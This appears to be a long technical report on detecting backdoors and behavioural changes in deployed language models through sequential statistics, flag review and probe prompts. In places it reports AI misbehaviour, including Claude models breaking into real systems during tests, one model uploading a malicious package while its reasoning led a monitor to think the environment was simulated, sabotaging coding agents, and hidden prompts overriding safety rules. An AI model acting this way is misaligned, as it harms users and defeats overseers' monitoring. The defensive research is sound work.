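CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and the average run length measures only how often this happens. Some operators would prefer a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if they check the results every hour. Ordinary significance tests don't provide this, because someone who recalculates a p-value as data arrive and stops as soon as it falls below 5% is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

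An e-process provides such a limit. It is a running score that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the system is sound, the score's expected value is at most 1 no matter when the operator decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a sound system's score ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 20, a sound system therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it, no matter how often anyone checks.

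The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the system is faulty, at odds that would be fair if it were sound. In the coin example, each head multiplies the gambler's money by 1.3 and each tail multiplies it by 0.7. If the coin is fair, the multipliers average 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. A gambler who turns one dollar into twenty has either been very lucky or found a real bias. This particular score is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the running total in Wald's test.

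The guarantee covers only false alarms. Polson and colleagues point out that a valid e-process may have no power to detect anything. For example, a gambler who stops betting after the first hour risks no false alarm but will miss any later fault.

When the time of the change is unknown, the falling total is a problem again, because a gambler who has bet against a sound system for months will have almost no money left when the fault arrives. Dividing the first dollar among many gamblers who start at different times solves this. A weighted sum of e-processes is still an e-process if the weights add up to one. In the example service, one gambler starts at each of the year's 36.5 million readings with an equal share of the dollar, which adds 17.4 nats to the evidence needed. Keeping the chance of a false alarm during the year to at most 5% then requires 3.0 + 17.4 = 20.4 nats. For a fault that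 affects 1 in 1,000 requests, that takes about 188,000 readings, or 1.9 days, slightly longer than the 1.6 days from the simple CUSUM formula.

### When nobody knows what the fault will look like

All these rules need an assumption about the faulty system, such as a flag rate of 0.0015. A wrong assumption can delay an alarm far more than waiting for extra evidence does. Suppose the gambler bets on 65% heads but the coin lands heads 55% of the time. The average evidence per toss is 0.55 × 0.262 − 0.45 × 0.357 = −0.016 nats. The total tends to fall even though the coin is biased, because 55% is closer to fair than to 65%. It may never reach 3.0 nats, which would take about 600 tosses if the gambler had bet on 55%.

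A monitor can be very slow to detect a fault smaller than the one it was tuned for. If the operator tunes the rule for a flag rate of 0.0015 and the fault raises the rate only to 0.0012, the accumulated evidence tends to fall. Because CUSUM resets at zero, it could still fire by chance, but usually only after a very long time. A rule tuned for 0.0012 would still detect a rise to 0.0015, in about 2.4 days instead of 1.6. It is therefore safer to tune for the smallest fault that matters, even though this makes detection of larger ones somewhat slower.

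Another solution is to bet on several possible faults at once. If a gambler divides the money equally among ten candidate flag rates and one of them is right, the log of the winnings is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, below what betting everything on that rate would have earned. In the 1-in-1,000 case, making up that shortfall takes about 21,000 readings, or 5 hours. But the gambler has to divide the money before seeing the results. Polson and colleagues give the example of two gamblers, one who stakes everything on heads and one on tails. One of them is certain to double the money after one toss of a fair coin, so a report that mentioned only the winner would always seem to show evidence of bias. An operator who runs ten alarm rules and looks only at the highest score makes the same mistake.

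The gambler can also estimate the fault rate from past observations and use the estimate for the next bet. The guarantee still holds as long as each bet uses only earlier data. This method is slow at first because the early estimates are poor.

### Proposals for language models

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to audits in which an expert decides after each case what to test next and whether to stop. The audits look for a failure mode, which in the experiments is a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which the system's accuracy falls below a target. The paper compares fixed bets with learned ones, and bets that start at a single time with bets spread over many starting times.

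In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system that did worse on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones, and ran 100 audits for each setting. An auditor who already knew where the failure lay could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 checked answers, while auditors who had to find it needed more. Of the methods that had to find the failure, the one that learned the failure rate and spread its bets over starting times detected the most failures. Audits with a fixed sampling plan often missed the failure and passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues warn that a reader could mistake such a pass for proof that the system is robust.

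The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a target of 83%, the same method again did best among the auditors who did not know the weak categories beforehand. The method learned to choose notes from the categories where the system did badly.

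These audits are fast because each checked case provides strong evidence. When accuracy is 58% instead of 83%, each case provides about 0.17 nats, so reaching 3.0 nats takes about 17 cases. For a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests, one reading in the example service provides about 1/1,600 as much evidence. An audit is therefore a good way to confirm a suspected weakness in an identifiable group of inputs. It helps little with a backdoor whose trigger the auditor cannot guess, because the inputs that activate it make up far less than 5% of the total.

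Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes continuous monitoring of deployed models with change-detection rules such as CUSUM. The operator would score each completed interaction, for example on accuracy, refusals, user corrections or errors affecting one group of users, then measure how the score normally behaves and apply an alarm rule to it. An alarm could lead to a human review, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of one feature. The article does not test the approach on a live service, so it gives no measured delays.

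Xie stresses that interactions with a language model are not independent. Users react to earlier answers, agents repeat similar steps, and a model's reply becomes part of the next prompt. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe how Lai extended both Wald's test and the bound on detection delay to dependent observations. The long-run average evidence per observation then replaces the KL divergence, if that average settles quickly enough. However, the operator has to calculate the evidence in each reading given the earlier ones.

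Ignoring the dependence between flags can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the example monitor still produces 100 false flags a day, but in groups of ten, because a customer's template triggers it ten times in a row. A CUSUM rule that treats the flags as independent would add about 4 nats for each group. With a threshold of 17.4, it would raise a false alarm every few days, rather than less than once in 10,000 years as expected if the flags were independent.

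## False alarms, base rates and the cost of checking

A rule that only counts flags would need about 3,800 years to detect the example service's backdoor. A person who reads the flagged responses may be able to spot a true flag much sooner, but they would have to read many false flags first, and that work is wasted if they don't recognise the true one.

### How often a flag is true

The base rate is how common a fault is among the things examined, before anyone runs a test. When it is very low, most flags are false even if the monitor is accurate. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are true:

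share true = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

In the example service, one response in a million is harmful. The monitor flags 50% of harmful responses and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 2,000 flagged responses is harmful (0.0000005/0.0010005).

Most people ignore the base rate when they judge by intuition whether a positive result is correct, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

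Axelsson applied the rule to software that detects break-ins on a computer network. A small network might produce 1,000,000 log records a day and face two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the software flags every intrusion record and one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its flags are true. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But if it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, like the example monitor, only 2% of its flags are true, even with perfect recall.

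The false-flag rate matters just as much in the example service. Even if the monitor's recall doubled, only 1 flag in 1,000 would be true. For half of the flags to be true at the present recall, the monitor could flag no more than one in every 2 million harmless responses.

Axelsson expected a security officer to stop caring about alarms once 98% of them were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. Intruders can exploit this. According to Axelsson, security specialists have long known that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is the working day, when staff are used to false alarms.

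An unchecked flag should also barely change anyone's estimate of whether a model is backdoored. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the example backdoor should raise that to about 10.005% after one flag.

### What checking buys

If a reviewer reads every flagged response and always judges correctly whether it is harmful, one confirmed case justifies an alarm. The mean delay then falls from thousands of years to 20 days, the mean wait for the first true flag. Checking about 100 flags a day at five minutes each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes a day, or about 167 hours for each true case.

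If the monitor scanned every response, the wait would fall to two days, but checking 1,000 false flags a day would take ten or eleven full-time reviewers. The work per true case would still be 167 hours, because true and false flags would both increase tenfold. The operator would therefore detect a backdoor sooner for the same total effort, but if the model had no backdoor, reviewers would do ten times as much checking every day without finding one.

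Five minutes is enough time for a reviewer to read an ordinary chat response but not an agent's work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites an average adult reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a reviewer can read about 1,600 tokens in five minutes, and a coding agent can write that many in less than a minute.

Companies therefore use AI to check most flags. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Checking those by hand at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 working years, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Those four incidents involved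 seven test runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's routine monitoring of agents inside the company flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. An AI system filters and summarises the flags, and people review about 50. If people in the example service read flags at the same rate, one in 2,000, but chose them at random, the mean wait for a true one would be 110 years. Reviewing so few flags can work only if the AI filter puts true cases near the top, so the filter's recall matters as much as the monitor's.

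OpenAI's monitor also sends people few alerts. According to IT Brief UK, it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day. Many came from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it catches misbehaviour employees would not notice.

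### Whether reviewers recognise a true case

The 20-day figure assumes that reviewers recognise every true case. If they recognise only half, the mean wait doubles to 40 days, and users receive 40 harmful responses instead of 20.

The available evidence suggests that people may do worse than that. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. If reviewers rejected 44% of harmful responses, the mean wait would be about 45 days. The developers were busy writing software, so people employed to check flags may do better. But a reviewer at the example service sees one true case in 2,000 and so gets very little practice.

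Fatigue can cancel the benefit of reading more responses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions and becomes less careful with each request. In the model, safety is greatest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. This is a simulation, not a study of people, but the effect is easy to reproduce in the example service. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of true cases when they check 100 flags a day, and the mean wait is 22 days. If the operator starts reading every response without hiring more reviewers, they must check 1,000 flags a day. If they then recognise only 5% of true cases, the mean wait rises to 40 days.

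AI reviewers don't get tired, but the model they are checking can mislead them. Anthropic used earlier incidents to test monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the whole environment was simulated. A person who sees only an AI's summary could be misled in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time.

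AI reviewers may also put in less effort when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked short financial reports for mistakes and looked up more figures when told that mistakes were more common. That is sensible, but it would lead to very light checking of a queue in which 1,999 out of 2,000 flags are false.

An operator can counter this by adding known harmful responses to the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. Pistillo and colleagues propose using such planted cases to measure human oversight. Five a day would add 25 minutes of work in the example service and raise the share of harmful responses in the queue from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20. After 60 days, the operator would know the share of planted cases that reviewers catch to within about six percentage points. That figure would overstate their ability to catch a real backdoor's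 output if the planted cases were easier to spot.

Reviewers can also mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. If they do this with one false flag in 1,000, they will raise a false alarm every ten days, twice as often as they see a true case. Limiting false alarms to one a year would require an error rate below 1 in 36,500, which is unrealistic for a five-minute judgement. The usual solution is a second, slower check. If the first reviewers pass on one flag in 100, an engineer receives about one a day and can spend an hour on it. To stay within one false alarm a year, the engineer can wrongly confirm no more than 1 in 365 of these flags.

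Even a response that is certainly harmful may not come from a backdoor, because a sound model also makes mistakes. If a sound model writes seriously insecure code once in 100,000 responses, the example monitor will flag such a mistake every two days, ten times as often as it flags the backdoor. One confirmed case is therefore enough for an alarm only if a sound model would almost never produce it, as with an unrequested bank transfer to a stranger. To tell whether insecure code came from a backdoor, the engineer would have to repeat the request with parts removed and see whether the flaw disappears.

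### The cost of waiting and the cost of false alarms

In *Counting the Bandages*, checking a whole report takes nine lookups of three minutes each, and a missed error wastes ten hours, so full checking is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of reports contain an error. By the same reasoning, a five-minute check of a flag that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true is worthwhile only if catching a true case saves more than 167 hours of work, or the equivalent in money.

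At $60 an hour, checking 100 flags a day costs about $182,500 a year. Suppose one backdoor a year gets into the service and, if nobody caught it, would produce 365 harmful responses over the whole year. Checking prevents about 345 of them, so it is worth the money if each one would do more than about $530 of damage. If a backdoor is likely only once in ten years, each would have to do more than about $5,300 of damage. An agent that can move money could easily do that much, but a chatbot that produces odd text probably could not.

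For faults common enough for a rule such as CUSUM to detect, the operator has to choose a threshold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The best threshold minimises the total of two costs:

yearly cost = cost of a false alarm × false alarms per year + faults per year × harm per day × delay in days

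Raising the alarm threshold by one nat makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, but it delays a true alarm by the time the monitor takes to collect one more nat of evidence. The combined cost of false alarms and harm from delayed detection is lowest when the yearly cost of false alarms equals the harm that a year's faults do in that extra time.

Suppose one fault occurs each year, affecting 1 in 1,000 requests and causing 1,000 harmful responses a day that each do $10 of damage. The example monitor collects about 10.8 nats of evidence a day from this fault, so it takes 2.2 hours to collect one nat, and the fault does about $920 of damage in that time. The operator should therefore spend about $920 a year on false alarms, regardless of what each one costs. The table compares a day of closer review with withdrawing the model.

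| Response to an alarm | Cost if the alarm is false | Best time between false alarms | Delay for a true alarm | Harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | $500 | about 200 days | 14 hours | $6,000 |
| Withdrawing the model | $1,000,000 | about 1,100 years | 31 hours | $13,000 |

A false alarm costs 2,000 times as much in the second row, but the best delay is only about twice as long. An operator who withdrew the model at the lower threshold would prevent 17 hours of harm, worth about $7,000, but would spend about $1.8 million a year on needless withdrawals.

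When the sum reaches the lower threshold, the operator can start reading every response and so collect evidence ten times as fast. Collecting the rest of the evidence needed to justify withdrawal then takes less than two hours instead of 17, so the operator can withdraw the model after about 16 hours.

The rule requires a guess at how often faults occur, but a rough guess is enough, because changing it by a factor of ten moves the best threshold by 2.3 nats, which changes the detection delay by about five hours.

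### Splitting the traffic

A fault that is rare across the whole service may be common in one part of it. Suppose the service has 10,000 customers who each send 100 requests a day, and only one of them uses the trigger phrase, in one request a day. The trigger then appears in 1 in 100 of that customer's requests, and the flag rate for those requests is about 0.006, six times the normal rate.

The operator can run a separate CUSUM chart for each of its 10,000 customers, reading ten responses a day from each. If the whole service is to have one false alarm a year, each chart can raise one only every 10,000 years, or every 36.5 million readings. An alarm therefore needs 17.4 nats of evidence, as with the single chart. Each of the affected customer's responses provides about 0.0058 nats, so reaching that threshold takes about 300 days.

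| Arrangement | Nats needed | Nats per day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chart for all traffic, 10% read | 17.4 | 0.0000125 | 3,800 years |
| One chart per customer, 10% read | 17.4 | 0.058 | 300 days |
| One chart per customer, all read | 19.7 | 0.58 | 34 days |
| Affected customer's chart alone, 10% read | 8.2 | 0.058 | 142 days |

The last row shows how much watching many streams of data slows detection. An operator who knew which customer to watch would need only 8.2 nats. Having to watch all 10,000 adds the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.2 nats, or about 160 days. An operator who skipped this correction and allowed each chart one false alarm a year would get 27 false alarms a day.

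*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proves that no rule with a finite average run length can guarantee that false detections make up at most 5% of reported customers at every time an operator might stop to report. Even if no customer is affected, such a rule will eventually raise an alarm, and every detection it has reported by then is false.

At a 10% reading rate, separate charts for each customer are much slower than a perfect reviewer, but they do not depend on anyone recognising the harm. They also help identify the affected customer, who will have about 18 flags by day 300, 15 of them true, while a typical customer will have three. Checking all 18 takes an hour and a half.

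An operator can combine the two methods by checking a flag only if the same customer had another in the previous 30 days. In a sound service, about 26 flags a day pass this test, which cuts the daily checking time by three quarters, to just over two hours. For the backdoor confined to one customer, the mean wait for a true flag that passes doubles to about 41 days.

Splitting helps only if the trigger is concentrated in one of the parts. If the same one triggered request a day were spread across 100 customers, the trigger rate for each would be 1 in 10,000, and an affected customer's chart would take about 3,800 years to collect 17.4 nats, the same time as the single chart for all traffic. The operator therefore has to guess in advance which visible feature of the traffic the fault will be tied to, such as the customer, the language or the tool in use. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured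 Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this as a choice between sensitivity and breadth, since a measure that fits the eventual change detects it fast and one that fits poorly may not detect it at all.

Dividing the traffic in more ways adds fairly little delay, however. Using ten different divisions into 10,000 parts instead of one raises the evidence needed by 2.3 nats, which adds about 40 days for the affected customer when 10% of traffic is read.

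Separate charts are a poor choice for a fault that affects many customers at once, because none of them uses the evidence in the others. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) describes an alternative that adds up the CUSUM scores of all streams. But if only one customer is affected, the sum also contains the random variation of 9,999 healthy streams. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) describes a compromise in which the operator assumes that a certain fraction of streams has changed, and streams that look normal get little weight. A simpler option is to run a single pooled chart alongside the separate ones and split the false-alarm allowance equally between the two approaches. This raises the alarm threshold by only 0.7 nats, which delays detection by about 12 days for a single affected customer.

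### Alarms caused by changing traffic

The false-flag rate depends on what users ask. Suppose 5% of the example service's requests are about chemistry, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the answers to those requests and about 1 in 1,900 of the other answers. This gives the usual overall rate of 0.0010. If the share of chemistry questions doubles to 10% in exam season, the flag rate rises to 0.00147. That is almost the 0.0015 expected from a fault in 1 in 1,000 responses, so a CUSUM tuned to that fault would probably fire within a day.

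Monitoring the requests a model receives can show that they have changed, but not whether the model still works properly, so a change in requests is not enough reason to discount an alarm. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this kind of indirect monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, for cases where the true outcomes are not yet known. The monitoring detected every artificial change in the transactions' features, but none of the changes in which only the features' relation to fraud changed. Solozobov also warns that alarms about harmless changes erode trust and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

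A better approach is to check whether the responses have changed more than the new mix of requests can explain. In exam season, the operator should expect about 147 flags a day, so that number is no reason for an alarm. A fault in 1 in 1,000 responses would raise the total to about 197.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a general method of this kind, called a weighted conformal test martingale. The unweighted version scores how strange each new observation is, for example by the gap between a model's prediction and the true outcome, and ranks that score among those from an earlier period when the system worked properly. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the gambler in an e-process can bet on the ranks. But the gambler would also profit from a harmless change in users, because the new observations would no longer resemble the old ones.

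The weighted version corrects for this by giving more weight to earlier observations that resemble current requests. In exam season, each earlier chemistry answer would count twice, and each other answer about 0.95 times. The method estimates the weights with a small classifier trained to tell recent inputs from earlier ones. A second gambler bets only on whether the inputs have changed, and its winnings determine when the reweighting starts. If only the main gambler makes a large profit, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have moved too far from the earlier data for reweighting to work.

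In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 observations without making the predictions less reliable. The unweighted method raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. In a second test, they brightened some images. The unweighted method raised an alarm when the brightening was slight, while the weighted one did so only when it was severe.

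The correction barely affected detection time. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed on three datasets, the weighted method took 116, 190 and 173 observations on average to raise an alarm, and the unweighted one took 115, 192 and 170. A method that tracked the prediction errors directly, with the same limit on false alarms, took three to five times as long.

These tests used conventional prediction models and required the true outcome of every case. An operator of a language model rarely knows the true outcomes, but could use the monitor's score for each response instead. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on accurate weights, which are harder to estimate for free text than for a table of patients' ages and incomes.

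Another remedy is to take the number of events as given and test only how they are distributed. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored two models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, even if the model still ranks them correctly. Xu's main test therefore checks whether the loans repaid in a given month are the ones the model rated most likely to be repaid, however many there are. In data from 2016 to 2025, a separate test for the overall level raised an alarm on both models, while the main test raised none. An operator could similarly take the day's 147 flags as given and test whether an unusual share came from one customer. This would miss a fault that increased flags equally for all customers, so it can only supplement a test of the total.

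The monitor is often a language model itself, and an update may make it stricter or more lenient. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes this from a change in the monitored system by testing the monitor on its own stream of reference cases. It compares several alarm rules on that stream. A rolling z-test, a standard significance test repeated as data arrive, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs on two datasets where nothing had changed. An e-process raised them in about 3% of runs and detected most of the real changes.

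Human judgements can also correct an unreliable monitor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a second model's assessments of a question-answering system with a small number of human labels. When the questions were made harder, the combined method raised an alarm sooner on average, and its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% limit. The system itself had not changed, so although such an alarm shows that accuracy has fallen, the operator still has to find out why.

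Correcting for changes in traffic can hide a backdoor that was there from the start, because the trigger changes the requests but not how the model responds to a given request. If the trigger is the year 2027 in the system prompt, every request looks new on 1 January, and a weighted method that includes the year among its inputs may attribute the harmful responses to unfamiliar traffic. If the operator leaves the year out, the requests look the same as in December, and the method will treat the rise in harmful responses as a change in the model's behaviour.

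## Sending the same test prompts again to catch a changed model

A monitor's flag rate can rise because users ask more chemistry questions, even if the model has not changed. An operator can avoid this problem by repeatedly sending the model the same test inputs, called probe prompts. A lasting change in the answers then suggests that the system has changed. Probe prompts can also reveal tampering before anyone uses a backdoor's trigger, because further training usually shifts weights throughout the model, which also changes its answers to unrelated questions.

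The operator first sends each test prompt several times, because the answers vary, and stores the answers as a baseline. The operator then resends the prompts on a schedule, compares the new answers with the baseline, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance can explain. After dealing with the alarm, the operator records a new baseline so that later tests don't detect the same change again.

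Resending the same test prompts is most useful to companies that rent a model and cannot inspect its weights. An endpoint is a particular model at a particular provider's address.

### Testing for a change in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that a regulator could run on a model it has already certified. For each prompt, the tester compares an answer from the original model with one from the current model. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, bets on how the next two scores will differ. The accumulated winnings form an e-process, a running measure of the evidence that the model's behavior has changed. The researchers set the threshold for an alarm so that the chance of a false one is at most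 5%.

The tester can also set a tolerance, ε, for changes too small to matter. The test then divides the winnings by e^ε after each prompt, which subtracts ε nats of evidence, so evidence builds up only if the average prompt adds more than ε nats.

The researchers first set the tolerance to zero. They removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. More heavily altered versions took fewer prompts to detect. On unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

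They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and text classification, and its answers became more toxic each time. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the difference they measured when they changed only the settings that control the model's randomness. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. With higher tolerances it detected fewer, as intended.

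In a translation test, the tolerance was set at the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. Llama 3 was then replaced with Aya-23-8B, a model trained for many languages. The average translation score rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and the test detected the replacement in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

A tester who sends all the prompts at once can finish within minutes or hours, but at 100 prompts a day, 2,000 prompts take 20 days. A test with a tolerance cannot run indefinitely, because the tolerance subtracts 0.0038 nats of evidence per prompt. At 100 prompts a day, that comes to about 139 nats in a year, which the evidence from a late change would have to offset before the alarm could fire. The operator should restart the test regularly, accepting up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

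### Tracking the probabilities behind one token

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used them to detect model changes by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token in reply.

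Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same, because a server processes each request alongside others and different requests reach different hardware. The researchers therefore used a permutation test. They took ten samples from each of two versions, averaged each token's log probability within each set, and measured the average gap between the sets. Then they pooled the 20 samples, repeatedly split them at random into two sets of ten, and measured the gap after each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the original gap.

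There are 184,756 ways to split 20 samples into two sets of ten, and swapping the two sets leaves the gap between them the same, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 92,000. That is small enough for hourly testing, because an operator who runs 8,760 tests a year and accepts one false alarm in that time needs a threshold of 1 in 8,760. The usual 5% threshold would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

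To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five models, 290 in all. They made each version by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They compared their method with two others. One gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, called Model Equality Testing, compares the text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

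| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The AUC is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a larger difference than a test on an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's higher AUC may be due to chance, but tracking costs over 2,000 times less. The AUC does not show how many changes the test would catch with a threshold as strict as 1 in 8,760.

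Log-probability tracking's advantage was clearest for small changes. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half of the weights were missing, and the algebra questions reached it when one in 16 were missing. Log-probability tracking reached it with one in 1,024 or fewer missing. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and trains a small addition to the model. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights only about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A backdoor added with LoRA may therefore be harder to detect. None of the 290 versions contained a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would catch one.

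### From the sampling interval to the delay

If an operator runs a test at regular intervals of length T, a change at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next test. If each test independently detects the change with probability p, the operator needs 1/p tests on average, so

mean delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Interval between tests | Every test detects the change | Half of tests detect it | One test in ten detects it |
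|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | about 67 days |

Collecting the samples can add to the delay. The $0.14 a year pays for only one log-probability request an hour, so the tenth request after a change comes 9.5 hours later on average. A large change may show up before then. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year and cut the mean delay to 30 minutes if every test detected the change.

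Suppose someone adds the one-in-a-million backdoor to the example service's model, and the change is large enough for every test to detect. Requests with the trigger arrive once a day on average. Sending ten probes an hour gives a 98% chance of an alarm before the first harmful response. With one probe an hour and a ten-sample test, the chance is about 67%. The monitor that reads 10% of live responses would take 20 days to detect the backdoor and let about 20 harmful responses through.

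The p-values from successive tests need an alarm rule designed for repeated use, such as an e-process. In the *Who Drifted* experiments, a standard change detector tuned on clean data also kept false alarms at the permitted rate but missed a subtle change.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Chauvin and colleagues could obtain log probabilities from only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), showed how to detect a changed model without log probabilities.

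One detection method uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Such a prompt can produce either token even at temperature zero, the setting that normally makes a model choose its most likely token every time. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short random prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

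Each test then sends five border inputs three times. On altered versions of nine models, this gave an AUC of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best rival method that used only text scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

However, fifteen answers can mislead by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to the same prompt agree a quarter of the time. This would happen for all five prompts in one test out of 1,024, or about every six weeks with hourly tests. In their field study, the researchers tested once a day and counted a change only if the average difference from the baseline stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule avoids many false alarms but takes at least several days to confirm a change.

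In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured detection delays. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with the baseline using a permutation test. It adds up evidence from successive tests and raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

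The researchers changed a model on their own server while the system tested it every hour. They replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded it, ran it on different software, and quantised it (stored its weights less precisely to save memory). The next test detected each of these changes, within about an hour. The system needed 18 tests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which would take about three days if an operator tested every four hours. Hourly testing uses 19,200 requests a day, which is about 2% of the example service's traffic but 19 times the traffic of a service with 1,000 requests a day.

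### Checking which model is answering

Some companies buy access to a model through a reseller, or relay, which may substitute a cheaper model to save money. Tests for this compare the reseller's answers with those of a trusted copy of the promised model, so they can detect a substitution made before the customer's first request.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues request one answer from the provider to each of 100 ordinary user prompts and generate 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted local copy of the model. They score every answer by how well the local copy predicts its tokens, then rank the provider's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, the provider's answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The tester needs the model's weights, so the method does not work for closed models.

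The researchers simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their traffic to an altered model. Averaged over those shares, the test's detection rate was 86% to 90% for hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. The average detection rate was 39% to 64% for models quantised to 4 bits per weight. For 8 bits it was 5% to 13%, hardly better than the test's allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers ran an unchanged model on a different graphics card, the test raised an alarm 6% to 9% of the time.

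Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask questions at the edge of a trusted model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. They keep the questions that the model answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong, because other models are less likely to give that answer. The test raises an alarm if a reseller's answers differ from the trusted model's stored answers more often than the trusted model's own new answers do.

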